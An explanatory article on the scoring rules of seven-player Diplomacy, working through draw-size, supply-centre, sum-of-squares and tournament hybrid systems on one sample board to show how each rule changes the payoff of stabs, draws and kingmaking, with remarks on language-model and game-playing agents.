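# Scoring rules for seven-player Diplomacy and how they shape language-model agents' incentives

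## How a game of Diplomacy ends and why it needs a score

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Each player runs one country, or power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The powers compete for 34 provinces called supply centres. A power that owns 18 of them wins outright, which players call a solo. The only luck is in the draw for countries at the start. Players need each other's help to make progress, but the rules don't require them to keep their word.

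Allan Calhamer finished designing Diplomacy in 1954, and AI researchers have used it as a test bed for decades. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a program that combines a language model with a planning system and that scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league. Researchers now also have ordinary language models play the game, to see whether they keep promises, deceive or gang up on a leader. The results depend partly on how the experimenter scores the game, because the scoring affects what those acts earn. Most games end without a solo, so how other outcomes are scored matters a good deal.

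### The rules of play

Every power starts with three supply centres and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. The other 12 centres start without an owner. Units are armies or fleets, all equally strong, and a province can hold only one at a time. A game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. In each turn, the players negotiate, write secret orders for their units, and then reveal all the orders at once. A unit can stay in place, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water.

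Support is central to the tactics. A lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender, because their strengths are equal. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the current official rulebook, gives the example of a German army holding Burgundy while a French army attacks from Marseilles. If a second French army, in Gascony, gives up its own move to support the attack, France has two against one and the German army must retreat or disband. The supporting unit may belong to a different power, which gives players something to negotiate over. A neighbour can double an attacker's strength at the decisive spot, but it can also promise support and then order something else.

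Players may tell each other anything, and even written agreements are not binding. In *The Invention of Diplomacy* (1974), Calhamer explained that he left promises unenforced because this was realistic and workable, since forcing players to honour alliances would fill the game with haggling and contract law. A stab is an attack on a power that the attacker had agreed to support or leave alone. Full-press Diplomacy allows free private negotiation, while no-press Diplomacy allows no messages, so players can signal only through their orders.

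Centres change hands only once a year, at the end of the Fall turn, when a power takes any centre its units occupy. A unit that enters a centre in Spring and leaves before the end of Fall takes nothing. Each power then adjusts its number of units to its number of centres, disbanding any surplus or building new units in vacant home centres it still owns. A stab in the Fall therefore gains the attacker a centre at once and may force the victim to remove a unit before the next Spring. The victim cannot win the centre back until the following Fall, or at all if play stops before then.

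### Solo, draw or stop

The first way a game can end is a solo, when one power owns 18 or more of the 34 centres after a Fall turn. Calhamer explained in *Objectives Other Than Winning* that a power with this simple majority, 18 units against a disunited 16, can generally go on to conquer the whole board, so the game may as well stop there. He would have preferred a threshold of 16 or even 12, but a low threshold makes it too easy for a player to threaten to throw the game to someone else.

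Players can also agree to a draw. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the previous edition, everyone who still has pieces on the board then shares equally. The 2023 edition keeps the equal share for everyone who still has supply centres. A power with one centre therefore gets the same share as a power with 15.

Many players think it unfair that all survivors share a draw equally, but Calhamer defended the rule. He argued that any survivor could still win if play went on, unlike a player who had been eliminated. A draw also needs consent, so a large power that resents sharing with a tiny one can refuse and try to eliminate it. If it fails, the tiny power's position must have some strength. Equal credit also gives the weakest survivor a reason to fight on when its collapse might hand the leader the game. But Calhamer saw a problem that every scoring rule since has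 shared: making a draw worth more leads some players to aim for one from the first turn, while making it worth less gives players less reason to unite against a leader.

The third ending is a stop at a set date. The 2008 rulebook doesn't include one, but the 2023 edition adds a turn limit (its example is the end of Fall 1907) and a limit in hours. At either limit, the power with the most centres wins, and tied players share the victory. Tournaments and researchers used set end dates before the rulebook included them. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues listed a turn limit among the possible endings, with each power's score depending on its centres. Unlike naming a winner, such a score also separates second place from fifth.

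Of the 156,468 games between humans that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected in *No Press Diplomacy*, 60.1% ended in a draw. The draw rates they list for the seven powers imply that the average draw was shared by between four and five powers. These games were played online, where a game can run for as long as the players like. In person, the usual obstacle to finishing a game is lack of time, and most games stop early, according to Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum*, an essay by an experienced tournament judge.

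### Why anyone needs a number

Seven friends who play a single game of Diplomacy to its end need no score, because either one player has won or the survivors have drawn.

A tournament has to turn results such as "survived with nine centres" and "shared a four-way draw" into numbers so that it can combine them across games. Under NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024), the rules for the 2025 world championship, a player's total is the sum of their best two results from three qualifying rounds plus the result of a fourth. The top 21 qualifiers then meet in a championship pool, where the last game earns a 50% bonus.

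Benchmarks also need a score. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports 116 anonymous games that a program called SearchBot played against people. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57. How good that record is depends on what a draw is worth. Under the scoring rules of the games it joined, SearchBot averaged 26.6% of the available points, compared with 14.3%, or one seventh, for the average human player.

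A program that learns or plans needs numbers even more, because it has to compare gambles. The essay *Diplomacy and Game Theory* gives the conventional order of preference: a win first, then a two-way draw, a three-way draw, and so on. That order is enough to rank finished games, but it doesn't settle whether a power with a safe three-way draw should attempt a stab that wins outright 40% of the time and otherwise loses everything. If a win is worth 1 and the draw one third, the stab is worth more on average. If the draw is worth one half, the stab is worth less. Paquette and colleagues had to choose such values when they trained their agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). Their reward was the average of two parts. The first gave the agent a point for each centre gained and took one away for each centre lost. The second awarded 34 points at the end of the game,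 all to the winner of a solo or divided in a draw.

Unfinished games are the hardest to score. An Arkenstone Publishing essay points out that, on a strict reading of the rules, they establish only which powers were eliminated, since any survivor might have gone on to win. The usual solution is to count centres. The essay accepts this for lack of a better method, but objects that a power often gains its lead in centres by making enemies, and stopping the game midway lets it keep the centres before those enemies can respond. Designers of experiments with language models have nevertheless counted centres too. Softmax, which runs a Diplomacy environment where language models play all seven powers, awards an outright win for 18 centres and otherwise scores each power by its share of the centres at the turn limit.

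### Payoff, stated objective and metric

A score can be used as a payoff, a stated objective or a metric, and the three need not agree. The payoff is what each power receives at the end under the rules of the game. The stated objective is what the experimenter tells the agent to pursue. The metric is what the researcher reports afterwards.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets off-the-shelf language models play full-press games. Their benchmark put each model in charge of France for 20 games, with a small model playing the other six powers, and stopped play at the end of 1925. The prompt for writing orders gave the objective as "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." The figure they reported, which they call the Game Score, works differently:

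Game Score = years survived + supply centres at the end + (for a winner only) years left before the limit

If France reaches the end of 1925 as the largest power, with 17 centres, it has won under the 2023 rulebook. Under the prompt, it has failed as badly as if it had been eliminated in 1910. Its Game Score is 25 + 17 = 42, counting years from 1900 as the published averages suggest, whereas elimination in 1910 would have scored 10. Taking an eighteenth centre in 1925 would have raised its score by only one point, to 43.

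An agent that takes its instructions literally should risk all 17 of its centres for even a small chance of gaining the last one it needs to win, although this gamble would be a mistake if it wanted a high Game Score. A low average may therefore come from a model that played badly or from one that gambled because it followed its instructions.

### Constant-sum payoffs and alliances

Suppose that every game is worth one point. A solo gives the whole point to the winner, and a draw divides it equally, so the seven payoffs always add up to 1. Game theorists call payoffs like these constant-sum, or zero-sum when the total is zero. Subtracting one seventh from every payoff makes the total zero without changing the choices players face, so Gray and colleagues can describe Diplomacy as a zero-sum game and still use one seventh as the par score.

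In a two-player constant-sum game such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses, so they have nothing to negotiate. With seven players, the total is fixed for the whole table but can vary for any smaller group. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) describes this in terms of Pareto efficiency, the condition in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Every outcome of a zero-sum game is Pareto efficient for the table as a whole, but the members of an alliance can all do better at the expense of the players outside it.

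Calhamer described a postal game that shows this in its simplest form. Three powers were left, with 17, 11 and 6 centres. If the smallest had attacked the middle one, the leader would have won at once, for payoffs of 1, 0 and 0. Instead, the two weaker powers joined forces and stopped the leader, and the game ended in a three-way draw worth one third each. Compared with a win for the leader, the draw gave the leader two thirds less and each ally one third more.

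Such an alliance is fragile because each member may do better by leaving it. Hughes and colleagues reduce the problem to a three-player game, Odd One Out, in which everyone picks one of two actions. A player who differs from both of the others takes the whole point; if all three match, each gets a third. Suppose the first player's choice is fixed. If the other two both match it, they get a third each. If only one of them switches, that player takes the point and the other gets nothing. If both switch, the first player takes it. When Hughes and colleagues simulated two learners, each adjusting its own play to raise its own reward, the pair drifted towards that last result and earned nothing. They also generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games at random, and 54% contained a dilemma of this general kind for two of the players.

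A late Diplomacy board can look much like Odd One Out. Two powers that hold a line against the leader share in a draw. If one stabs the other at the right moment, it may win a solo, but if both try it, the leader breaks through. Real Diplomacy games also have talk, reputation and many turns in which to retaliate. Odd One Out has none of these, so the comparison explains the temptation to stab better than it predicts the result.

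Whether the payoffs are constant-sum depends on the scoring rule. If only a solo counts, every power scores 0 in a draw, so the total drops from 1 to 0. The Game Score has no fixed total either, because each extra year that any power survives adds a point, so seven agents pursuing it would share an interest in keeping everyone alive. A variant called Welfare Diplomacy goes further. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) describes its rules: each power receives points every year equal to its centres minus its units, play ends after a fixed number of years, and there is no single winner. If every power holds the same centres with fewer units, they all score more. Language models that cooperate in that game can therefore all do better, whereas in a constant-sum game any gain by allies lowers someone else's score.

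## The main scoring rules, worked on one final position

Suppose a game ends with five of the seven powers surviving, owning 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1 of the 34 supply centres. No power has the 18 centres needed for a solo win, so each power's score depends on the scoring rule. The table gives each power's share of the points under the four main rules. In the formulas, c is the number of centres a power owns and n is the number of surviving powers.

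| Rule | Share of a survivor when nobody solos | 15 centres | 10 centres | 5 centres | 3 centres | 1 centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-only | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Draw-size | 1/n | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Supply-centre | c/34 | 44.1% | 29.4% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Sum-of-squares | c² / (sum of all the squares) | 62.5% | 27.8% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Depending on the scoring rule, the leader gets between zero and almost two thirds of the points, and the smallest survivor gets between zero and a fifth. Powers without centres get nothing under any of these rules. A solo winner takes all the points under solo-only, draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring. Supply-centre scoring has two versions, and only the one with a solo clause gives a solo winner all the points.

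### Solo-only scoring

Solo-only scoring gives 1 for a solo and 0 for every other result, including a draw. This is harsher than Calhamer's view, which Arkenstone Publishing summarises as recognising draws but no second place.

Human players seldom count only solo wins. *North American Face to Face Tournament Scoring Systems* (Birsan, 2003) surveys 16 tournaments, and none of those whose point values it gives counts only solos. David E. Cohen, a player, would prefer to count only solos. In *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (2019), a debate on the forum of the playing site webDiplomacy, he proposed that a player would rise one rank by winning a game and could rise again only by beating opponents who had all won before.

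Solo-only scoring records little that an experimenter can use. Most games end without a solo, so it would take many games to tell two agents apart. The rule is easier to use as an instruction, and the order-writing prompt in *Democratizing Diplomacy* amounts to it.

### Draw-size scoring

Under draw-size scoring, a solo winner takes all the points, and if nobody solos, the survivors share them equally. Calhamer himself devised the simplest version, the Calhamer Point. According to *Tournament Scoring*, a series of posts on a Diplomacy blog, it gives 1 point for a solo, 0.25 each for a four-way draw, 0.20 each for a five-way draw, and so on. Some versions divide 420 points instead, because 420 is divisible by every number from one to seven.

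Under this rule, a power does well by surviving, preferably with few others, and its number of centres has no effect. On the sample board, the leader has 14 more centres than the smallest power, but both score 20%. If someone takes the smallest power's only centre, the other four each rise to 25%.

This is the default rule on webDiplomacy, where people have finished more than 700,000 games. Players bet points to enter a game, and the bets form the pot (webDiplomacy's guide for beginners). Another site, PlayDiplomacy, used draw-size scoring for all its rated games in 2019, according to nopunin10did (2019), who took part in the same forum argument.

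That argument was partly about whether the rulebook requires draw-size scoring. A player called Peregrine Falcon thought it did, because under the rulebook the survivors share a draw equally. *Moderate scoring systems* (RoganJosh, 2022) quotes another player, JECE, who for the same reason rejects every rule that divides a draw unequally. Captainmeme, who prefers sum of squares, thought the passage might mean only that all survivors get the same result, a draw, and that a draw is worth the same however many share it. For example, a solo could score 100 points, any draw 10 and a loss 0. Players would then gain nothing by eliminating a small power before a draw. Captainmeme conceded that this scoring would not work for a long-running ranking, because the total points per game would no longer be fixed and people could climb simply by playing more games.

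### Supply-centre scoring

Supply-centre scoring treats size as success. A power's share is c/34, so each centre is worth 2.9% of the points to whoever owns it.

Some players were already judging their results by centre count in the early 1970s. Calhamer wrote *Objectives Other Than Winning* mainly to argue against a "Strong Second" system, according to *how to play diplomacy part 3 corrections* (2018), a blog post on his essay. He was thinking of players who were content to finish second on that count.

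On the sample board, the solo clause makes no difference. It matters if the leader takes all three centres from the fourth-placed power and finishes with 18, leaving the others with 10, 5 and 1. With a solo clause, the winner gets 100% and the rest get nothing. Without one, the four powers score 52.9%, 29.4%, 14.7% and 2.9%. The three surviving losers therefore score the same as if they had stopped the solo, so they have less reason to try.

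webDiplomacy used to offer the version without a solo clause, under the name "points per supply centre". A winner with 19 centres would take 19/34 of the pot, to use an example from *Moderate scoring systems* (2022). The alternative at the time was called winner-takes-all. The *Ghost-Rating FAQ*, a guide to the site's player ratings, advised people to collect as many centres as they could under points per supply centre, and to aim for a win or a draw under winner-takes-all. The site has since dropped points per supply centre, as a player explains in *Scoring systems and what they mean*.

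In *Scoring systems*, teccles (2020) suggested the version with a solo clause as a simpler system similar to sum of squares. Very small powers would still earn enough to make survival matter, and a power's score would not change when centres passed between two others. Softmax's environment for language models uses this version.

### Sum-of-squares scoring

Sum-of-squares scoring also counts centres, but it measures a power's size relative to the other powers. Each power's share is the square of its centre count divided by the sum of all the powers' squares. On the sample board the squares are 225, 100, 25, 9 and 1, which add up to 360, so the leader's share is 225/360, or 62.5%.

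The sum-of-squares rule may come from Australia or New Zealand. The World Diplomacy Database's *Scoring System*, a list of tournament systems, credits Squares-DAANZ to John Cain in 1999, and DAANZ is the two countries' Diplomacy association. In 2020, Gray and colleagues named draw-size and sum of squares as the two most common ways to score a draw. They used sum of squares in all their own research except anonymous games against people, where the human host chose the rule. They also trained SearchBot to predict final sum-of-squares scores from a position and use those predictions to choose its moves, so the rule affected how it played as well as how they measured it.

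Squaring favours the leader because it squares the ratio between any two powers' centre counts. The leader on the sample board has 1.5 times as many centres as the second power but gets 2.25 times as many points. Compared with the smallest power, it has 15 times the centres and gets 225 times the points.

Squaring gives a power with c centres a higher score than a plain share of centres would if c²/S is greater than c/34, where S is the sum of the squared centre counts. This simplifies to c > S/34. On the sample board, S/34 is about 10.6, so only the leader benefits. The power with 10 centres falls just below the threshold, and its score drops from 29.4% to 27.8%. The three smaller powers each lose more than half of what a plain share would give them.

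Each further centre is also worth more to a leader. If the leader on the sample board takes one centre from the second power, its share rises from 62.5% to 68.8%, a gain of 6.3 percentage points compared with 2.9 under supply-centre scoring. *Tournament Scoring* gives a similar example with a board of 12, 9, 8 and 5. If the leader takes one centre from the second power there, its lead over that power grows from 20 points to almost 33, and its share rises above 50%, so two such results would together outscore a solo and an elimination.

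A power's score can change even when its number of centres does not. Fifteen centres earn 71.2% if the other powers have 5, 5, 5 and 4, but only 48.3% if the two other surviving powers have 15 and 4. Captainmeme considers this the point of the rule, because a player trying for a solo needs a divided opposition, so the score of an unfinished game should reflect how divided the opposition is. Peregrine Falcon objected to the extremes. A power with 17 centres can get 85% of the points for a game it failed to win. A power with one centre gets between 1/546 and 1/184 of the points, even though it may have been essential to stopping the solo.

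### Tournament hybrids

Organisers of face-to-face tournaments have mostly mixed these ideas. The World Diplomacy Database lists 52 named scoring systems and sorts most of them by whether they reward draws, centres, rank or some combination.

The simplest hybrids add points for centres to the points for a win or draw. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* describes a common system in which every player gets one point per centre, and a further 60 points go to the winner or are split among the players in a draw. DixieCon, a North Carolina tournament, based its scores on finishing places as well as centres. According to Birsan, in 2003 it gave 270 points for a win, 70 for second place, then 50, 34, 20, 10 and 0 for the remaining places, plus 4 points per centre. Players in a draw pooled the points for the places they occupied. The five survivors on the sample board would therefore share 444 points,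 or 88.8 each, before adding the points for their centres.

Other systems are based on rank. Birsan's example is C-Diplo, which was typical of European tournaments. Any of the top three places beats any lower place regardless of centre counts, so having one more centre than the next player can be decisive. C-Diplo is still being proposed as a scoring system, including in NADF's *LV WDC2027 bid* (2025) to hold the 2027 world championship in Las Vegas.

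Many hybrids also pay a bonus for topping the board, which means finishing with the most centres. The system in NADF's *World DipCon @ Whipping 2025 Rules* (2025), called Haight, combines this bonus with points for rank and size. Survivors get 10 points per centre. First place adds 66 points, and each lower place adds 11 fewer than the one above it. A sole leader also gets 5 points for each centre of its lead over the second power. The leader on the sample board would score 150 + 66 + 25 = 241. A solo is worth 451, and the players it defeats still get a few points for their centres or for the years they lasted.

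*Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System* describes a gentler version of squaring used at ManorCon, a British convention, which replaced c² with c² + 4c + 16. Each survivor's score is its percentage of the total for all seven powers. Eliminated powers each add 16 to that total but score nothing. A solo scores 75, more than any power can earn without one.

The next table applies these systems to the sample board. It includes the rules that NADF had published for the same 2025 championship in August 2024: 10 points per centre, 60 points shared among the survivors and, for a sole leader, a bonus of twice its centre count.

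| System | 15 centres | 10 centres | 5 centres | 3 centres | 1 centre | Solo with 18 | Leader's score as part of a solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centres plus 60 | 27 | 22 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 78 | 35% |
| DixieCon (2003) | 148.8 | 128.8 | 108.8 | 100.8 | 92.8 | 342 | 44% |
| NADF, August 2024 | 192 | 112 | 62 | 42 | 22 | 400 | 48% |
| Haight | 241 | 155 | 94 | 63 | 32 | 451 | 53% |
| ManorCon | 49.5 | 25.7 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 75 | 66% |

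### Why organisers never settled on one rule

The organisers of the 2025 championship had replaced their August 2024 scoring system with Haight by November, according to NADF's *Whipping WDC Rules 2025* (2024). Two decades earlier, Birsan had found no uniformity in scoring across North America, and some of the reasons are practical.

One objection to draw-size scoring is that it produces too many ties over the three or four games of a tournament. *Tournament Scoring* shows that if a solo is worth 100 points, a player with one solo, a player with two two-way draws, and a player with one two-way draw and two four-way draws all finish on 100. Organisers can break these ties with a bonus for centres, but then grabbing centres may become as important as the result.

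Lack of time is another possible reason for the move away from draw-size scoring. In *Two Tier Scoring* (jay65536 and Mercy, 2019), a forum thread about a proposed new system, one player argued that face-to-face games usually stop between 1906 and 1911, when it is hard to have eliminated anyone, so most end as five-way draws. jay65536, one of the two main designers in the thread, disagreed. North American tournaments mostly have no fixed end year, yet sum of squares and a rank-based system called Carnage had almost entirely replaced draw-size scoring there too. jay65536 thought the real cause was draw-whittling, in which the stronger powers join forces to eliminate the weak so that fewer players share the draw. A generation of tournament players had found games more fun when the top powers could accept a large draw without losing points.

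Draw-whittling is hard to remove without hurting the small powers. Another player in the thread, Restitution, pointed out that when the total is fixed, a rule that rewards a tiny power for surviving must also reward others for eliminating it. Mercy's compromise gives half the pot to a leader with at least 14 centres and splits the rest equally among the other survivors. On the sample board, the leader would get 50% and the other four 12.5% each. The leader then has no reason to whittle the draw, but the other four still do. If nobody has 14 centres, all the survivors share equally, and they all have a reason to whittle the draw again.

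Organisers also disagree about what good play is. Eber Condrell, writing in the hobby magazine Diplomacy World (2024), described a draw-based system by the organiser Manus Hand that gives smaller survivors slightly more than larger ones. Hand reasoned that a player who ends with one centre has stopped a solo, while one who ends with 17 has failed to get one. Condrell, who prefers to count centres, had mocked the system for years before deciding it was consistent. Surviving as the smallest power takes skill if everyone else has a reason to cut that power out of the draw. Diplomacy World's *Proposed DipCon Scoring System* goes further and penalises larger powers in large draws. It gives each survivor an equal share of 100 points, then subtracts one point for each centre the player has more than the smallest survivor. On the sample board, the leader would get 6 points and the power with one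 centre 20.

Tournaments also differ in how many draws a solo is worth. In Birsan's survey, the Colorado tournament ARMADA gave 104 points for a solo and 56 for a three-way draw, before small adjustments, so two three-way draws could beat a solo and an elimination. Dragonflight, in Washington State, gave 61 for a solo and 20 for a three-way draw, so three such draws scored slightly less than one solo. The Origins tournament in Ohio described its scoring only vaguely so that players could not calculate their scores during a game.

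## When betrayal, draws and kingmaking pay under each rule

A player who knows the scoring rule can calculate how each choice would change its share of the score. The calculations in this section start from the same board of 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1 centres and change one thing at a time. They assume that the game will end in a draw with the board unchanged unless a player acts, and they ignore the end year. A "point" is one percentage point of the total score.

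### Whom to stab

Suppose the power with 10 centres can take one centre from any of the other four and keep it. Its gain depends on the rule and the victim:

| Victim | Solo-only | Draw-size | Supply-centre | Sum-of-squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, 15 centres | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 5 centres | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 3 centres | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 1 centre | 0 | 5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Under solo-only scoring, a centre is worth having only if it makes a solo more likely, so the best victim is whoever is blocking the attacker from reaching 18 centres. Under draw-size scoring, only a player's last centre is worth taking, because eliminating that player leaves fewer to share the draw. Under supply-centre scoring, a centre is worth the same whoever loses it, so a sensible attacker would pick the victim least able to retaliate. Sum-of-squares scoring is the only one of these rules under which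 taking a centre from the leader directly raises the attacker's score the most.

The reason is in the denominator. When a power with c centres takes one from a power with v centres, the sum of the squares changes from S to S + 2(c − v + 1), so the attacker's new share is:

(c + 1)² / (S + 2(c − v + 1))

An attacker scores more by taking a centre from a larger power, because that leaves a smaller sum of squares in the denominator. Taking one from the leader lowers the sum from 360 to 352 and gives the attacker 121/352, or 34.4%. Taking one from the smallest power raises the sum to 380, and the attacker gets only 31.8%. The gain also depends on the attacker's own size. If the smallest power takes a centre from the leader, it doubles in size but gains only 0.9 points.

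Under sum of squares, a power's score can also change when it does nothing. If the power with 5 centres takes one from the leader, the power with 10 rises from 27.8% to 29.2%. If the leader instead takes the smallest power's last centre, the power with 10 drops to 25.6%. Brumark, a player who replied to teccles, thought it valuable that everyone else gains when the leader loses a centre, whoever takes it, and that plain centre shares lacked this. teccles agreed that it was good for the game, but thought players often pull the leader back anyway, early on because they want to dominate the game themselves and later because they have to stop a solo.

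Theodoric, who opened the thread *Moderate scoring systems*, noticed that under sum of squares a player might lower its own score by eliminating a rival and splitting the centres with a large power. On the sample board, suppose the top two powers eliminate the power with 3 centres, and the leader takes two of them. The second power now has 11 centres, but its share of the points falls from 27.78% to 27.75%. Under draw-size scoring, it would have gained 5 points.

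Birsan (2004), in *Tournament Diplomacy Player Guide*, suggests a quick way for players to find out which way a scoring system leans. They should work out their own score with 7 centres on four different boards. Here are the results under three of the main rules (the first two boards leave one centre without an owner):

| Other powers' centres | Draw-size | Supply-centre | Sum-of-squares |
|---|---|---|---|
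| 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 14.3% | 20.6% | 28.0% |
| 10, 8, 8 | 25.0% | 20.6% | 17.7% |
| 15, 12 | 33.3% | 20.6% | 11.7% |
| 18, 4, 3, 2 | 0% | 0%, or 20.6% without a solo clause | 0% |

As the number of surviving powers falls from seven to three, the player's score more than doubles under draw-size scoring but drops by more than half under sum of squares. A player should therefore help eliminate weak powers under draw-size scoring and protect them under sum of squares.

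The tables leave out the risk that a stab lets the leader solo. The victim may be part of a stalemate line, an arrangement of units that can hold off the leader indefinitely. If the stab breaks the line and the leader solos, the stabbing power gets nothing under any rule with a solo clause. The largest risk of a solo worth taking is 1 minus the ratio of the stabbing power's present share to its share after a successful stab. For the power with 10 centres, eliminating the smallest power justifies a risk of up to 20% under draw-size scoring, 12.8% under sum of squares and 9.1% under supply-centre scoring. Stabbing the power with 5 centres for a single centre justifies a risk of up to 14.6% under sum of squares and none under draw-size scoring.

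RoganJosh used the draw-size version of this calculation in *How often do games draw?* (2020), another webDiplomacy forum thread. To break even, an attempt to cut a five-way draw to four must succeed 80% of the time, and an attempt to cut a four-way draw to three must succeed 75% of the time. Because orders are secret and simultaneous, the leader's breakthrough often depends on guessing where the defenders will be. If the leader needs to get only one 50-50 guess right to win, the others should accept a four-way draw. If the leader needs two, they break even by trying to eliminate the fourth player, and if the leader needs three or more, they should try it.

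### When to gamble a draw

Suppose the leader can either take a certain draw or try for a solo, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success is higher than the leader's share of the draw. That share is 0% under solo-only scoring, 20% under draw-size scoring, 44.1% under supply-centre scoring with a solo clause, and 62.5% under sum of squares.

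With an even chance of winning, the leader should go for the solo under the first three of these rules and take the draw under sum of squares. Sum of squares gives a power a high score for coming close to a solo, so it has more to lose by attempting one. Supply-centre scoring without a solo clause discourages the attempt even more. A solo with 18 centres is then worth only 52.9%, so the leader needs an 83.3% chance of winning to justify the attempt. Play can also continue after the game is won, since the winner scores more for every further centre. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* recommends counting no more than 18 centres for this reason.

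A failed attempt seldom costs a large power everything, though. If W is the share for a solo, D the share for the draw and F the share after a failed attempt, the gamble pays when the chance of success is above:

(D − F) / (W − F)

Suppose the attempt at a solo fails, the leader loses three centres to the second power, and the game ends in a five-way draw. The chance of success needed to justify the attempt falls to 36% under sum of squares and to 13.6% under supply-centre scoring with a solo clause. Under draw-size scoring it falls to zero, because the leader still gets 20% for the draw. One prominent defender of draw-size scoring, swordsman3003, who blogs about the game as BrotherBored, plays this way. He wrote in *How often do games draw?* that even a small chance of a solo is worth playing on for, since a draw at the end leaves him no worse off.

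If a rule scores a failed betrayal almost as highly as a draw, betrayal can be worthwhile even when it will probably fail. The proposal in Diplomacy World that penalises large powers in a draw also gives three points per centre to anyone who survives another player's solo. In Jim Burgess's example, Russia has 10 centres and could share a two-way draw with England for 50 points. If Russia instead stabs the smaller powers and races England to 18 centres, it scores 100 points for winning and 48 for losing with 16 centres, so it needs less than a 4% chance of winning to prefer the race. The rule would encourage players to take risks, as Burgess wanted, but Russia would also lose only two points, compared with the draw, if it reached 16 centres and let England win.

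Draw-size scoring discourages solo attempts more as a game goes on and fewer powers remain to share a draw. If a failed attempt loses everything, a power needs a 20% chance of success to break even against a five-way draw, 33.3% against a three-way draw and 50% against a two-way draw. Two allies who have eliminated everyone else therefore have less reason to stab each other than they had earlier. This helps to explain the complaint in *Tournament Scoring* that players under this rule rarely break an alliance to try for a solo. Thaddeus Black's Draw-Disvaluated Scoring, which a player described in the 2019 forum argument, addresses this by discarding half the points whenever a game is drawn, which halves each threshold.

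### Stopping a solo or allowing it

In the kingmaking case, the leader is about to reach 18 centres, and the power with 3 centres can either hold its place in the line and force the draw or step aside and let the leader win. The table compares what the 3-centre power would lose by stepping aside with what the second power would lose if the leader won.

| Rule | Loss to the power with 3 centres | Loss to the power with 10 centres |
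|---|---|---|
| Solo-only | 0 | 0 |
| Draw-size | 20 | 20 |
| Supply-centre, with solo clause | 8.8 | 29.4 |
| Supply-centre, no solo clause | 0 | 0 |
| Sum-of-squares | 2.5 | 27.8 |

Draw-size scoring gives every survivor the same incentive to stop the leader from winning. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the second-largest power bears nearly all of the loss in points if the leader wins, even though the leader may be able to win by breaking through a part of the line that a small power holds.

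Without a solo clause, the power with 3 centres loses no points as long as it keeps them. If the leader lets it take a fourth centre in return for stepping aside, it loses the game but gains 2.9 points. Calhamer saw that such bargains would arise easily, because a leader can promise to help another player to second or third place without hurting its own aims, but can never help anyone to a draw. The second power should lead the resistance, and Calhamer wrote that one content with its place "is the knocked-out bottom of the jug that might have contained the leader".

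webDiplomacy's old "points per supply centre" rule went further. captainmeme explained in *A New PPSC?* (2022) that it divided the points by centre count only when somebody soloed, and shared every draw equally. On the sample board the second power would get 20% for a draw but 29.4% if the leader won and it kept its 10 centres. It would gain 9.4 points by failing to stop the solo. With five survivors, any power with seven or more centres would prefer somebody else's win to a draw. President Eden, a player who remembered the rule, wrote in *How often do games draw?* that you could easily win from 14 or 15 centres if the second power had 10 or more, because it had so little reason to fight.

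teccles then counted the results of the site's full-press games. Under the old rule 63.5% of 27,084 games ended in a solo, compared with 42.2% of 12,725 under draw-size scoring. Among games with larger bets, which teccles used as a rough sign of stronger players, the figures were 60.6% and 20.3%. The difference is in the direction the incentives would suggest, but its size is hard to interpret. Players chose which rule to play under, and the solo rate under the old rule fell from about 70% in the earlier half of its games to about 50% in the later half. Something besides the scoring had changed.

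The thread also compares no-press games, of which 50.1% ended in a solo under sum of squares and 44% under draw-size scoring. The higher rate under sum of squares is unexpected, because the calculation in the previous part suggests that a leader should attempt fewer solos under that rule, and one experienced no-press player expected the same. Another player, AnimalsCS, offered a possible explanation. A France reduced to Spain and Portugal may hold a key part of the stalemate line. Under draw-size scoring it can expect a full share of the draw for holding on, but under sum of squares it gets almost nothing and may prefer to let Italy win so that its English rival doesn't. If that is right, small powers give away more solos under sum of squares than cautious leaders pass up. The counts can't confirm this because they don't show how each solo came about.

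These stakes all concern whether anyone solos. Once a solo is certain and a small power can only choose which of two powers wins, every rule with a solo clause gives it zero points either way. Under a rule without the clause, the small power should choose whichever winner will leave it more centres.

### The threat to throw the game

Throwing the game means deliberately letting another power win, and the threat to do it can keep a weak power alive. Norman's *Scoring Draws* describes a board with England on 14 centres, Russia on 13 and Italy on 7. Italy can't hold off both neighbours, but it can warn each that if it attacks, Italy will throw the game to the other. England needs four more centres to win and Russia needs five, so Italy has enough to give either the game.

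Under draw-size scoring, Italy's threat to hand England the win is believable. Italy can expect a third of the points while its neighbours leave it alone, so it has good reason to hold its position. Once they attack and its elimination looks certain, it will score zero whoever wins, so it loses nothing by carrying out the threat. If Russia attacks, it gains 16.7 points when the attack leads to a two-way draw and loses 33.3 if Italy hands England the win. Russia should attack only if it expects to succeed more than two times in three.

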